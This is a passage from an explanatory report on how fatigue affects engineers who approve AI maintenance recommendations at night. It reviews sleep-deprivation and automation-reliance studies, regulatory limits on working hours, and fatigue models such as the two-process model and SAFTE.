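Even so, the return to manual work matters for sign-offs because rejecting a recommendation means going back to manual work. If the engineer in the invented plant decides that the bearing is healthy, somebody still has to explain the vibration. A tired reviewer may be able to see that the AI is wrong but be much slower at working out what is right. That could make approval tempting for reasons that have little to do with trust in the AI, though the experiment did not test this.

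### Why tired people might try harder

The usual explanation for these results is psychologist Robert Hockey's compensatory control model. People under strain put in more effort to protect the goals they consider most important, and let less important ones slip. They may also switch to simpler strategies and narrow their attention. Their performance on the main task can therefore look normal while they work harder, feel worse and neglect side tasks, which is roughly what happened in the simulator.

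The opposite result would also have fit the model, because reading fewer gauges and trusting the aid would have saved effort too. Earlier experiments had found that operators sampled less information while monitoring a system after one night of sleep loss. Manzey's group had considered both possibilities in advance. To explain the extra checking, they suggest that people who know they are tired take fewer risks, or that clicking through the readings helps them stay awake. If the second explanation is right, the extra checking might disappear on a busy night, when staying awake is less of a problem than getting everything done.

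The reviewer's main goal probably matters a great deal. The experimenters had trained the students to diagnose faults and explicitly warned them to check the aid. An engineer woken at home may care most about keeping the reactor safe, avoiding blame for a breakdown, or going back to sleep. Only the first goal clearly calls for looking at the frequency spectrum.

Harrison and Horne (2000) reviewed research on sleep loss in *The Impact of Sleep Deprivation on Decision Making*. They concluded that short-term sleep loss doesn't affect performance on complex, rule-based and logical tasks, seemingly because people find them interesting and make up for their tiredness with effort. They attributed worse performance on simple tasks mostly to monotony.

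A later meta-analysis led by the psychologist Christopher Wickens found that complex work does get worse with hours awake, with repeated short nights and at the low point of the body clock, but less severely than simple reaction-time and vigilance tasks. *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, by Clegg, Wickens and colleagues, summarises the meta-analysis as finding that lost sleep did about three times as much harm during the biological night as during the day. Lack of sleep therefore impairs an engineer more at 4:30 a.m. than at 4:30 p.m.

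Sign-offs don't all fall on the same side of that line. Diagnosing an ambiguous vibration pattern is complex and fairly absorbing, but approving the fortieth routine inspection of the night is closer to a vigilance task, and the reviewer may not make the extra effort that protects performance on the diagnosis.

### Checking more without catching more

Clegg and colleagues tested whether the body clock alone produces the extra checking, without a night of lost sleep. They used the same life-support simulation with 49 participants, testing some at 5 a.m. and others at 5 p.m. Nobody had to stay up, but those tested at 5 a.m. had probably slept less than usual.

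The 5 a.m. group checked the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often, especially in the period before the aid first failed. They also took more diagnostic steps when the aid gave its wrong diagnosis than when it gave a correct one. The 5 p.m. group did not, though the difference between the groups on this measure was not quite significant. So far this resembles the Berlin result.

But the extra checking did not make the 5 a.m. group more accurate. Across both groups, accuracy was 89% when the aid was right, 17% when it was wrong, and 66% on a later fault with no aid. Accuracy is the share of a person's repair orders that were correct, so someone who followed the wrong advice and then fixed the mistake would score 50%. At most about one person in six can have got the repair right at the first attempt when the aid was wrong. Clegg and colleagues write that the additional monitoring helped the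 early-morning group diagnose the fault that the aid got wrong, which is hard to reconcile with the lack of a difference in accuracy.

Differences in training probably explain much of the gap between the two experiments. The Berlin students had four hours of practice and then passed a test on a separate day. The participants here worked through a slide presentation for 30 to 40 minutes and practised for five minutes. They could open the right gauges without knowing which readings would show that a diagnosis was wrong. Accuracy was also so low in both groups that time of day could hardly have made it worse.

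Extra effort helps a tired reviewer who knows how to read the evidence but does little for one who doesn't, which shows how competence differs from readiness. A plant that sends night-time requests to whoever is on duty may have a larger problem with that person's competence than with their fatigue.

Participants also did a second task, a simulator in which they had to track a target, manage fuel, answer radio calls and watch for warning lights. They did most of this as well at 5 a.m. as at 5 p.m. Only their detection of a red warning light got worse, falling from 85% to 64%, and only when the tracking was difficult. Watching for the light was the dullest part of the task and the one participants cared about least, so the compensatory control model would have predicted its decline.

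### Advice that nobody can check

In both simulators, participants could find evidence that the aid was wrong with a few clicks. People who have no such evidence behave differently. In *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* (Häusser, Leder and colleagues, 2016), 96 students estimated the flight distances between pairs of European cities. Forty-six had been awake for 24 hours and the other 50 had slept normally. After each first guess, students saw an estimate attributed to an earlier participant, ranked either 7th or 52nd out of 100 for accuracy, and could then revise their own.

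The researchers measured how far each student moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

A student who first guesses 400 km, is advised 500 km and settles on 450 km has given the advice a weight of 50%. Sleep-deprived students gave advice an average weight of 43%, compared with 34% for rested students. Most of the difference came from the weaker adviser, whose estimates were off by 55% on average. Sleep-deprived students gave that adviser's advice a weight of 34%, and rested students 22%. For the stronger adviser, the weights were 53% and 47%, and the difference was not significant.

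The tired students had some reason to take more advice, since their first guesses were slightly worse. With the good adviser, they caught up with the rested group, and both groups finished with an average error of about 23%. If the tired students made a mistake, it was relying more on an adviser they knew to be mediocre.

The advisers were supposedly human, and estimating a distance is very different from diagnosing a pump. Still, the contrast with the simulator studies suggests that tired people may check more when checking is easy and defer more when it is hard. Nobody has tested this within a single experiment. If so, 4:30 a.m. is an especially bad time to send hard-to-check text to the engineer's phone. Checking in a real plant also takes 20 to 30 minutes, compared with about 20 seconds in Berlin, and it is much harder to make up for lost sleep with extra effort for that long.

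A small US Army study suggests the opposite for weak advice. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022) had 22 drone operators search for vehicles in a flight simulator with an aid that was either 90% or 70% accurate. The operators took part in the evening, after a duty day of more than 12 hours. Those who felt most fatigued trusted the 90% accurate aid more, and the 70% accurate aid less, than less tired operators did.

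These operators could look at the target area and see whether the aid was right, so the result is consistent with the rule of thumb. It is weak evidence, though. Splitting 22 people by aid and by three levels of fatigue leaves fewer than four in each group on average, and the standard trust questionnaires showed no overall difference between the two aids. Wilson and colleagues also recorded how operators used the aid, but the finding about fatigue is based only on how much the operators said they trusted it. The researchers tried to recruit rested operators for comparison, but the operators had one free day a week and none wanted to spend it in the simulator.

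### Trained personnel through a night awake

*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) studied 36 active-duty military personnel, the participants who most resemble a plant's reviewers. All were formally trained to find threats on the seabed in sonar images. They stayed awake for a little more than 24 hours and searched four sets of images, at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., about 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day. In three of the sessions, software circled possible targets, and participants had to accept or reject each circle. The software missed some targets and circled some things that weren't targets. Its accuracy is secret but stayed the same throughout.

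Accepting a wrong circle is very similar to approving a wrong recommendation, so the results directly give a miss rate and a false rejection rate. Confidence is on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Session with the software | Miss rate | False rejection rate | Targets found | Confidence in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested (7 a.m. or 6 p.m.) | 26.8% | 21.7% | 79% | 2.1 |
| About 12:30 a.m. | 21.2% | 17.4% | 81% | 2.2 |
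| 7 a.m. after a night awake | 23.1% | 19.4% | 78% | 2.5 |

Neither error rate rose, even though participants rated themselves as very sleepy by the end. The evidence was too weak to tell whether the miss rate had changed, but it doesn't show the increase that a readiness check is supposed to prevent.

Participants did get worse at knowing when they were wrong. In the rested sessions, a participant was more confident in a randomly chosen correct detection than in a randomly chosen false alarm roughly 75% of the time. By the last session the figure was 70%, where 50% would mean that confidence was no guide to which was correct. Confidence in correct detections had stayed the same, while confidence in false alarms had risen slightly. The drop is modest, but it matters in this job because the stated confidence helps determine what the navy sends to investigate. In a plant, a reviewer who feels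 sure is less likely to call a colleague.

Trust in the software fell over the same period, from 3.4 to 2.9 on a seven-point scale, but people accepted and rejected its suggestions much as before. A tired reviewer's stated trust in the AI may therefore be a poor predictor of what they will approve.

Every night session included the software, so nobody can tell whether it helped tired people keep up their performance. Smith and colleagues doubt that it did, partly because it made no difference when people were rested, and partly because trained personnel in an earlier study had kept up their performance through the night without it. They credit expertise and practice. However, the tired sessions always came last, and participants got faster from session to session, finishing in 73 minutes at the end compared with 103 when rested. Practice could therefore have masked some loss from fatigue.

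### Two hours at the same screen

Long sessions seem to affect reliance differently from lost sleep. Wohleber, Calhoun and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact Of Automation Reliability And Operator Fatigue On Performance And Reliance*, had 131 people supervise several simulated drones for two hours. The researchers kept the work undemanding so that boredom would tire people. An aid recommended an answer to each surveillance task, and the participant had to confirm or change it. The aid was right 87% of the time for some participants and 60% of the time for others. Reliance, meaning the share of recommendations that people confirmed, fell as the session went on, and it fell further with the less reliable aid.

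A fuller analysis of the same data shows that accuracy fell along with agreement, so people weren't simply showing healthy scepticism towards the aid. In the harder task, they decided whether to authorise a strike after checking whether the aid had correctly marked enemy tanks. With the less reliable aid, their accuracy began to drop after about 45 minutes and stayed low for an hour. They also let more images time out without opening them.

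When agreement with the aid and accuracy both fall in a task with two possible answers, the false rejection rate must have risen. If the aid is wrong, a person either agrees with it or answers correctly, but not both, so those cases add the same amount to the sum of the two figures whatever the person does. The sum can fall only if people reject more of the aid's correct recommendations. The participants had not become better at spotting errors. The researchers suggest that weighing the aid's advice felt like one more chore, and that tired people stopped doing it.

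Accuracy then recovered in the last 15 minutes, when participants could see from the drones' progress on a map that the end was near. This suggests they had been able to do the task all along and had stopped trying as hard, though it doesn't rule out some real loss of capacity. *Fatigue, automation and autonomy*, a review of research on automated driving and drone control, likewise treats depleted mental resources and regulation of effort as two basic mechanisms that can operate in the same person.

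Anthropic's test of permission requests found nearly the reverse. Its testers refused fewer dangerous commands after they had answered many requests. The most likely reason for the difference is how often the machine was wrong. Even the better drone aid was wrong about one time in eight, which gave people regular reasons to doubt it, while Anthropic's testers saw a long run of harmless requests and got used to approving them. If that explanation is right, reviewers in a long session put in less effort and also learn what to expect. Once they stop weighing the evidence, they respond as they have learned to, which with a good AI system will usually mean approving.

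After a night without sleep, people in the Berlin simulator made an extra effort because they knew they were tired and had an interesting problem to work on. A reviewer who has spent two hours on easy approvals gets no comparable warning. A readiness check based on sleep would flag the sleepless person and pass the reviewer, though on this evidence the reviewer may be the riskier of the two.

### Changing course when the facts change

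The most alarming laboratory result on sleep loss is that sleep-deprived people struggle to learn that an approach has stopped working, an ability the simulator studies hardly tested. *Feedback Blunting* (Whitney, Hinson and colleagues, 2015) reports a Washington State University study of 26 healthy adults, half of whom went 62 hours without sleep. The university's account, *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis* (Ferguson), describes the task. Participants saw numbers on a screen and had less than a second to decide whether to respond to each one. They learned which numbers called for a response by winning or losing pretend money. The researchers then reversed the rule without telling them. Rested participants caught on within 8 to 16 numbers, while sleep-deprived participants had almost no success even after 40.

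This is compatible with the simulator results, in which tired people coped well with the aid's first failure, because the tasks make different demands. A student checking a diagnosis against a gauge needs only to read the gauge and reason about it, while a participant in the reversal task has to notice that outcomes have changed and overwrite what they had learned. A 2023 review, *Temporary amnesia from sleep loss*, makes the same distinction, reporting that sleep loss has little effect on logical reasoning but impairs people's ability to use the results of earlier choices to guide later ones.

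If that is right, a tired reviewer should judge a single recommendation reasonably well on the evidence but be poor at noticing, over several hours, that the AI has started to go wrong. Suppose someone miscalibrates a set of sensors at midnight, and the system then recommends repairs on four healthy pumps. The first recommendation would look like an ordinary mistake. To see a pattern by the third, the reviewer has to remember how the first two turned out, which the sleep-deprived participants failed to do. Sleep loss would also undermine one of the better remedies for automation bias, which is letting reviewers see the aid fail, because that helps only if they learn from it.

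Sixty-two hours awake is far beyond any normal shift, though, and a maintenance reviewer has minutes to decide rather than a fraction of a second. There is some evidence of milder effects after less sleep loss. According to *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making* (2024), people were worse at using bad outcomes to guide risky choices after as little as eight hours of sleep deprivation, well before their attention consistently suffered.

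Another experiment makes the figure of 97% of readings opened less reassuring. *Sleep deprivation alters choice strategy without altering uncertainty or loss aversion preferences* (2015) found that people choosing between gambles used as much information after a night without sleep as before it, but relied on different information. When they stood to gain, they shifted from information that identified the best option to information that identified a good enough one. A tired engineer might likewise open every chart and settle for the first one that fits the diagnosis. The tired students in the Berlin experiment didn't do this, since 15 of 16 caught the error, but each wrong reading there flatly contradicted the aid.

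### Volunteers for a night and staff for years

Apart from the navy's trained personnel and the Army's drone operators, the participants in these experiments were mostly students. Nearly all participants knew when they could stop. The Berlin students earned €150 for two long sessions and two days of training, and they could work hard because they would not have to do it again the next night. The late recovery in the drone experiment shows how much it can help to know the end is near. A technician on the sixth night of a rota has no such end in sight, and may sensibly hold back some effort.

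Staff also have far longer to grow complacent. The Berlin aid had been right 36 times across both sessions before it failed, whereas a plant's reviewer may have approved several hundred good recommendations and no longer feel the need for special care when tired. Extra vigilance could well be a reaction to novelty that wears off after a few weeks.

One bad night after a good week differs from months of short sleep. *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating* (2025) suggests that restricted sleep makes people put less effort into combining feedback over time. If so, regular shift workers may compensate less than the volunteers did. They also may not recover fully between shifts. In *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation* (2026), 40 participants stayed awake for 40 hours. They still made more errors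 after sleeping for three hours, and returned to normal only after a further night with eight hours in bed. An on-call engineer who gets three hours of sleep between two call-outs may not have recovered by the second.

Some differences favour the staff. Experienced reviewers know what a faulty bearing looks like, and the sonar study suggests that such knowledge survives a night awake. People who tolerate night work badly may leave it, so those who remain could cope better than a random student. Häusser and colleagues excluded people who regularly worked late, and the Berlin group excluded extreme evening types, who might have coped with the night more easily. There is no good way to add up these differences, and they may not all point towards more errors.

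Approval records from real shifts could answer part of the question, but only if someone knows which recommendations were wrong. Approval rates might be higher at 5 a.m. because reviewers are careless, or because the plant only wakes people for serious faults. A useful study would compare the same reviewers' decisions on similar wrong recommendations early and late in a shift, and again after several weeks of night shifts.

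None of these experiments tested people woken from deep sleep by a phone call, like the engineer in the invented plant. The Berlin students and the military personnel had been awake all night, and the 5 a.m. participants had got up and travelled to the laboratory, so all of them had time to notice that they were tired and decide to be careful. An engineer with sleep inertia has not had that time, and can approve the request before getting out of bed.

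## Estimating fatigue from sleep, time of day and hours worked

The cheapest way to estimate a reviewer's fatigue is from sleep, time of day and hours worked, which requires no sensors. Plants already record when people start and finish work, and they can ask reviewers about last night's sleep. Regulators have long relied mainly on hours worked. Mathematical models add sleep and time of day, and produce a fatigue score for any minute of the night.

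### Limits on working hours

Some maintenance staff already work under rules that act as a crude readiness check. The most detailed American ones cover nuclear power plants and are in Subpart I of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) fitness-for-duty rule, 10 CFR Part 26. *§ 26.205 Work hours*, in the government's online eCFR, limits people in covered jobs to 16 hours of work in any 24 hours, 26 in any 48 hours and 72 in any seven days. It also requires ten hours off between work periods, or eight when a crew changes schedule, and one 34-hour break in every nine days. Maintenance workers on 12-hour shifts must also average two days off a week, unless the plant keeps their average week to 54 hours. During the first 60 days of an outage, when the reactor is shut down for refuelling or repairs, they need only one day off in seven.

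A plant needs a waiver to exceed a limit, and the procedure in eCFR's *§ 26.207 Waivers and exceptions* is close to a readiness check. A manager must first decide that the extra work is necessary for safety or security. A supervisor then assesses the worker face to face, no more than four hours before the work begins. The assessment must consider at least 14 days of work history, the time of day, and whether fatigue could affect tasks that matter for safety. In an example from NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Managing Fatigue*, four people in two teams repair important equipment over successive 12-hour shifts. The manager decides once that the job justifies waivers, but a supervisor assesses each worker before every shift.

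None of this would apply to the engineer in the invented plant, even if the pump were at a nuclear site, because nuclear plants may leave unscheduled help from home, such as technical advice by phone, out of a person's working hours if it totals no more than about 30 minutes in one break. If an engineer wakes at 4:30 a.m., approves a repair and goes back to sleep, the plant can therefore count the night as unbroken rest.

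The NRC's fatigue rule might not cover the engineer's job either. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Protecting Against Fatigued Nuclear Plant Workers* explains that the NRC narrowed the rule to people with hands-on tasks, such as operators and maintenance workers. It left out engineers who do calculations because a second engineer checks their work and a third person approves it. That reasoning doesn't apply to an AI recommendation, because the reviewer may be the only check on it.

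The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements*, proposed in June 2026, would keep the basic limits but let plants use alternative ones for up to 60 days when a storm, an epidemic or a similar event keeps staff on site. More plants could assess fatigue by video if a trained person is in the room with the worker. Plants would still keep fatigue records but would no longer send the NRC an annual report. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a separate proposal for very small reactors would let some operators design their own fitness-for-duty programme, for instance if no credible operator or maintenance error could cause more than a set radiation dose. The strictness of the check would then depend on how much harm a mistake could do.

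Rules for aircraft maintenance are looser and vary widely between countries. *Fatigue Risk Management in Aviation Maintenance* (Hobbs, Avers and Hiles, 2011) surveyed them and found that the only US limit was a requirement that airline mechanics get 24 hours off in every seven days, or the equivalent within a calendar month. A mechanic who took the days off at the start of one month and the end of the next could legally work 52 days in a row. New Zealand required eight hours off in the 24 hours before the work, and China capped the normal day at eight hours and the week at 40. Britain had no legal limit specific to maintenance staff, but its aviation regulator commissioned guidelines from the shift-work researcher Simon Folkard, who recommended shifts of up to 12 hours, or 13 with overtime, and at least 11 hours between shifts.

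After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) concluded that the operators were probably fatigued from 12-hour shifts, which some had worked for 29 days in a row, and that this made it harder for them to realise that a tower was overfilling. On the CSB's recommendation, the American Petroleum Institute (API) published a voluntary fatigue standard for refineries, Recommended Practice 755 (RP 755), in 2010.

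The CSB's *Draft Recommendations Evaluation for Public Comment* (2013) found the standard's first edition too permissive. That edition allowed seven 12-hour days in a row in normal operation and 14 during outages, although API's technical guide associated more than five with reduced safety. The CSB also objected that the edition relied heavily on workers to notice and report their own fatigue, which people judge badly. The second edition turned several recommendations into requirements and added guidance on call-outs. The CSB accepted it, according to the board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2021). Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), regards the standard's limits as triggers for further risk assessment. It warns that people who consistently work up to these limits may build up a chronic sleep debt.

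The first edition of API's *Fatigue Risk Management Systems for Personnel in the Refining and Petrochemical Industries* (2010) would not have helped much with the engineer who approves recommendations by phone. Call-outs are the relevant category for that engineer, but the document defines a call-out as summoning someone to the work site, which excludes an approval given from bed.

Long hours affect attention. *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation* (Kayser, Puig and Estepp, 2022) cites research in which medical interns who worked about 85 hours a week had twice as many attentional failures as interns who worked about 65. But hours worked are only a stand-in for lost sleep and time awake, and sometimes a poor one. Suppose the colleague in the control room got up at 7 a.m. and started a first night shift at 10 p.m. By 4:30 a.m. this person has worked six and a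 half hours, which is well within every limit above, but has been awake for 21 and a half.

### The two-process model

In 1982, the sleep researcher Alexander Borbély proposed a two-part model that accounts directly for time awake. Sleep pressure, S, builds up while a person is awake and declines during sleep. The daily rhythm, C, rises and falls with the body clock whether or not the person has slept.

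Daan, Beersma and Borbély (1984), in *Timing of Human Sleep*, gave the model constants that researchers still use. S runs from 0 to 1, and t is the number of hours since the person woke up or fell asleep:

awake: S = 1 − (1 − S at waking) × e^(−t/18.2)

asleep: S = (S at bedtime) × e^(−t/4.2)

Sleep pressure, S, rises towards 1 while a person is awake, closing about 63% of the remaining gap every 18.2 hours. During sleep it falls towards 0, losing about 63% of its value every 4.2 hours. It falls much faster than it rises, so eight hours of sleep can make up for sixteen hours awake. These time constants come from recordings of the slow brain waves of deep sleep, which are stronger after a longer time awake, and not from tests of how well people work.

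For the daily rhythm, the published curve combines five sine waves into a slightly lopsided wave. A plain cosine is close enough for an example:

C = 0.1 × cos(2π × (clock time − 16.5) ÷ 24)

The 0.1 is a common value for the size of the daily swing. The 16.5 is based on the assumption that the engineer is most alert at 4:30 p.m. and least alert at 4:30 a.m. In the original model, C helps determine when people fall asleep and wake up. Later researchers subtracted it from S to estimate sleepiness, so a higher S − C means a sleepier person.

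Suppose the engineer normally sleeps from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. After enough of these nights, S repeats the same daily cycle, rising from 0.09 on waking to 0.62 at bedtime. When the phone rings at 4:30 a.m., five and a half hours of sleep have reduced S to 0.62 × e^(−5.5/4.2), or 0.17. Subtracting the daily rhythm, which is at −0.10, gives a score of 0.27.

If the engineer has slept only from 1 a.m. to 6 a.m. for the past week, S is 0.73 at bedtime. When the phone rings three and a half hours later, S has fallen to 0.73 × e^(−3.5/4.2), or 0.32, and the score is 0.42. The table also covers the same engineer on an ordinary afternoon and the colleague on a first night shift, who also usually sleeps from 11 to 7.

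| Reviewer | Sleep pressure (S) | Daily rhythm (C) | Sleepiness (S − C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer at 4:30 p.m., after normal nights | 0.46 | +0.10 | 0.36 |
| Engineer woken at 4:30 a.m., after normal nights | 0.17 | −0.10 | 0.27 |
| Engineer woken at 4:30 a.m., after a week of five-hour nights | 0.32 | −0.10 | 0.42 |
| Colleague at 4:30 a.m., awake since 7 a.m. | 0.72 | −0.10 | 0.82 |

The model does well with the colleague, who would be cleared under a limit on working hours. But it also implausibly rates the well-rested engineer as more alert when the phone rings at 4:30 a.m. than in the middle of the afternoon, partly because it has no term for sleep inertia. That omission alone would make the basic model unsuitable for on-call staff. The three-process model, a later version by Torbjörn Åkerstedt and Simon Folkard, adds the missing term.

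The daily swing of 0.1 may also be too small. That value suits the timing of sleep, but performance may drop by more at night. Subtracting C also makes the early morning equally harmful to everyone, however much sleep they have lost, whereas the meta-analysis that Clegg and colleagues summarised found that lost sleep does much more harm at night.

### One short night or seven

In the basic model, nearly all the effect of short sleep appears on the first night. The score is 0.41 after one short night and 0.42 after a week of them, so the score for the week is less reasonable than it looks on its own.

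The engineer's sleep pressure (S) on waking shows why. It is 0.09 after normal nights, 0.20 after the first short night, and 0.22 after the second and every later short night. Nineteen hours awake shrink any difference in S to 35% of its size, and five hours of sleep shrink what remains to 30%. Only about 11% of today's difference is left tomorrow, so last week's sleep has almost no effect on the model's estimate. The model also predicts a very quick recovery, with S on waking almost back to normal, at 0.10, after one eight-hour night.

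In *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues (2003) assigned 48 healthy adults to different amounts of sleep in a laboratory. Some had eight, six or four hours in bed each night for 14 nights, and others went three nights without sleep. Participants regularly took the PVT, the reaction-time test whose scores most fatigue models are designed to predict. In the six-hour and four-hour groups, lapses of attention kept increasing through the two weeks. By the end, these groups' performance on the study's tests had declined as much as it would after up to two nights without sleep.

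The participants barely noticed their performance getting worse. Their ratings of sleepiness rose over the first few days and then changed little, and did not clearly separate the four-hour group from the six-hour group. Kayser and colleagues conclude from this and similar research that people's own ratings are an unreliable guide to their performance during a run of short nights. The slow brain waves also increased at first and then hardly changed. This explains the basic model's mistake. Its constants describe those brain waves, which it predicts fairly well, but performance seems to depend on a slower process as well.

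Van Dongen's group found that, for both kinds of sleep loss, lapses rose almost in a straight line with the total time people spent awake beyond 15.84 hours a day. The engineer who sleeps five hours a night is awake for 19 hours, which exceeds that threshold by 3.16 hours a day, or about 22 hours over a week. By this measure, that is equivalent to staying awake for 38 hours in one stretch. The comparison is rough, because it applies an average from young, healthy volunteers to one engineer. Even so, it suggests a much larger effect than a score that rises from 0.41 to 0.42.

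According to Kayser and colleagues, one night of sleep can restore performance after a period with no sleep, but people who have had several short nights in a row need several nights to recover. Two normal nights at the weekend might not be enough for an engineer who has been on call all week.

### How SAFTE and later models keep track of sleep debt

SAFTE, short for Sleep, Activity, Fatigue and Task Effectiveness, is probably the best-known attempt to correct this. Hursh, Redmond and colleagues (2004) describe it in *Fatigue Models for Applied Research in Warfighting*. In place of sleep pressure it has a reservoir that holds 2,880 units when full. Every hour awake drains 30 units, so a full reservoir would last four days. The model predicts effectiveness as a percentage:

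effectiveness = 100 × (reservoir level ÷ capacity) + daily rhythm − sleep inertia

The emptier the reservoir, the faster sleep refills it. Someone who sleeps eight hours uses 480 units during the day and has to regain 60 per hour of sleep, while someone who sleeps five hours uses 570 and has to regain 114 per hour. Sleep refills the reservoir at that higher rate only after the level has fallen a long way, which takes several days. Later versions also gradually reduce the reservoir's capacity during a run of short nights, which slows recovery.

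SAFTE also addresses two of the other faults. It subtracts up to about five points for sleep inertia, which fades within two hours of waking, and it makes the daily swing larger as the reservoir empties. An engineer who has slept too little therefore loses more points at 4:30 a.m. than a rested one.

*A New Mathematical Model for the Homeostatic Effects of Sleep Loss on Neurobehavioral Performance* (McCauley, Kalachev and colleagues, 2009) adds a second, slower process to the two-process model, so that the level to which a person recovers can drift over days and weeks. In this model, performance eventually levels off if people are awake for less than about 20 hours a day, and keeps getting worse if they are awake for longer.

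These corrections help, but performance after short nights is still harder to predict. *Sleep, time, and space* (Maki, Fink and Weaver, 2022) reviews a study in which 16 volunteers spent 45 days on a simulated space mission. They could sleep for five hours on weeknights and eight hours at weekends, a schedule similar to an on-call engineer's. Four fatigue models predicted how PVT performance would change over the mission and within each day, but they were less accurate on days after five-hour nights.

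### Do the scores predict accidents?

A model that predicts reaction times may not predict mistakes. The best-known test against real accidents comes from American railways. In *Validation and Calibration of a Fatigue Assessment Tool for Railroad Work Schedules*, Hursh, Raslear and colleagues (2006) obtained locomotive crews' work histories for the 30 days before each accident. Human factors had caused 400 of the accidents, and other problems, such as faulty track or equipment, had caused 1,000. The team used SAFTE to estimate each crew's effectiveness at the time of the accident, then compared these estimates with the share of working time crews spent at each level of effectiveness.

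Human-factors accidents were more common than expected at scores below 90, and the risk grew as scores fell. At scores of 50 or less, these accidents were 65% more likely than expected by chance. Other accidents showed no such relationship, which is the most convincing part of the study. If low scores had merely coincided with nights that were more dangerous for some other reason, accidents from broken equipment should have increased too.

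The increase in risk became statistically reliable below a score of 70. The team equated that score with being awake for 21 hours after a normal night's sleep, or with a blood alcohol level of 0.08%, the drink-driving limit in most American states. By that comparison, the colleague in the control room, who has been awake since 7 a.m., reaches a score of 70 at 4 a.m., six hours into the first night shift.

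A 65% increase is still only a modest reason to refuse somebody's approval. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers on average approve 20 of every 100 wrong recommendations, and that the railway figure applies to sign-offs. Reviewers with the lowest scores would then approve 33. Passing their decisions to average reviewers would prevent 13 mistakes, but the low-scoring reviewers would have caught 67 of the 100 anyway, and every correct recommendation in their queue would be delayed too. It is also doubtful that the figure applies to sign-offs at all, since the simulator and sonar studies found no clear rise in the miss rate after a night awake.

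Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on maintenance decisions, and the records for one may not exist. An anonymous aircraft technician with over 25 years as a lead mechanic told Hobbs and colleagues that tired coworkers make mistakes, and added, "We don't document them. We simply fix them." Unlike a railway accident, which is described in a report, a needless bearing replacement may be recorded only as a closed work order.

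### Guessing how much someone slept

The railway study had no record of when the crews slept, so it estimated their sleep from their working hours. Most employers would have to do the same. The estimates were good enough to show a pattern across 1,400 accidents, but they may not be accurate enough for a sign-off, which depends on how tired one person is on one night.

The two versions of the engineer have the same roster, the same hours at work and the same phone call at 4:30 a.m., but one scores 0.27 and the other 0.42, entirely because of sleep that the plant doesn't record. *Benefits of fatigue risk assessment tools*, from Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), warns that many models assume staff get enough good sleep whenever they are off duty. A new baby, a noisy street or a second job can easily prevent that.

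The plant could ask engineers how long they slept, but they may overstate it. Maki and colleagues review a study of 44 airline pilots who kept sleep diaries and wore wrist monitors. The pilots slept an average of 5.7 hours before early flights, and their diaries overstated how long they had slept. In the basic model, an engineer who reports going to bed at midnight rather than 1 a.m. would lower the score from 0.42 to 0.34, about halfway back to the score of someone fully rested. Honest mistakes of this size are likely, and staff may also have reasons to hide their fatigue.

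Asking about sleep might still be worthwhile. Maki and colleagues review another study, which combined data on 237 long-haul pilots. Pilots who had slept more in the previous 24 hours responded faster on the PVT before a flight, while how long they had been awake made no detectable difference at that point. If maintenance staff are similar, a plant may learn more from asking how much a reviewer slept last night than from knowing how long ago they got up.

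People react differently to the same sleep loss, so even perfect sleep records would not be enough to estimate a reviewer's fatigue accurately. Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues (2004) kept 21 adults awake for 36 hours on three separate occasions and found that largely the same people coped badly each time. Differences in their recent sleep did not explain this. A standard model gives all of them the same score, so using it will delay some reviewers who are coping well and pass others who are not. A plant could adjust the model to each person by collecting test results over many shifts, but this would take considerably more work.

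### Thresholds from transport

A plant needs a threshold to turn a score into a decision, and most existing thresholds come from transport. There is no strong reason to expect them to suit a sign-off. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a driver or pilot controls a vehicle continuously, so a few seconds of sleep can be fatal. In maintenance, the main danger is a mistake caused by impaired thinking. Maintenance workers can also often pause, slow down or repeat a step, so an engineer who dozes off for ten seconds while reading a work order will probably just reread it.

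ORR advises companies to check any threshold against their own operations, because the same level of fatigue can carry very different risks in different jobs. It also says the link between fatigue and safety is complex and non-linear, and may depend on the task, whether colleagues can help, and the use of automated systems. All three factors apply to an engineer who reviews AI recommendations alone at night.

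The Fatigue and Risk Index is a British spreadsheet for comparing shift patterns. Its fatigue score is the estimated percentage chance that someone on a given shift will reach 8 or 9 on a nine-point sleepiness scale, where 9 means fighting sleep. Its risk score compares the chance of an accident or error with that on a reference pattern of two 12-hour day shifts, two 12-hour night shifts and four days off, so a score of 2 means twice the risk.

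HSE withdrew the index from its website in June 2021, according to the notice on HSE's *The development of a fatigue / risk index for shiftworkers*. The spreadsheet needed an outdated version of Excel, and its design did not make its limitations clear enough. HSE also knew of cases in which people had misused it to justify work patterns that clearly needed changing. HSE still considers such models useful as one part of a wider system for managing fatigue, and people who have a copy of the index may use it if they have the expertise. Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway tracks, still provides the tool and instructions in *Fatigue Reduction*.

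HSE sets no pass mark for the index, but an unofficial one has circulated since a 2008 survey of British rail companies. The survey found that the great majority of their work patterns scored below 30 to 35 for day shifts and 40 to 45 for night shifts. These figures describe what companies were achieving at the time, and HSE and ORR both warn against treating them as proof of good practice. A plant that used 45 as the night-shift limit in its approval software would accept sign-offs on shifts where, by the index's estimate, up to 45% of staff struggle to stay awake.

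## Testing or monitoring the reviewer before the sign-off

A schedule-based model gives the same score to everyone who slept and worked the same hours. A direct measurement could distinguish between two engineers who slept equally badly but cope differently, and it could detect a bad night that nobody reported. Researchers have tried asking people how sleepy they are, timing their reactions, filming their eyes, and recording their brain and heart activity. The simplest of these methods detect a night without sleep quite well in the laboratory. They are much less reliable at detecting ordinary tiredness at work, and there is little evidence that any of the methods identifies the reviewers who will approve a wrong recommendation.

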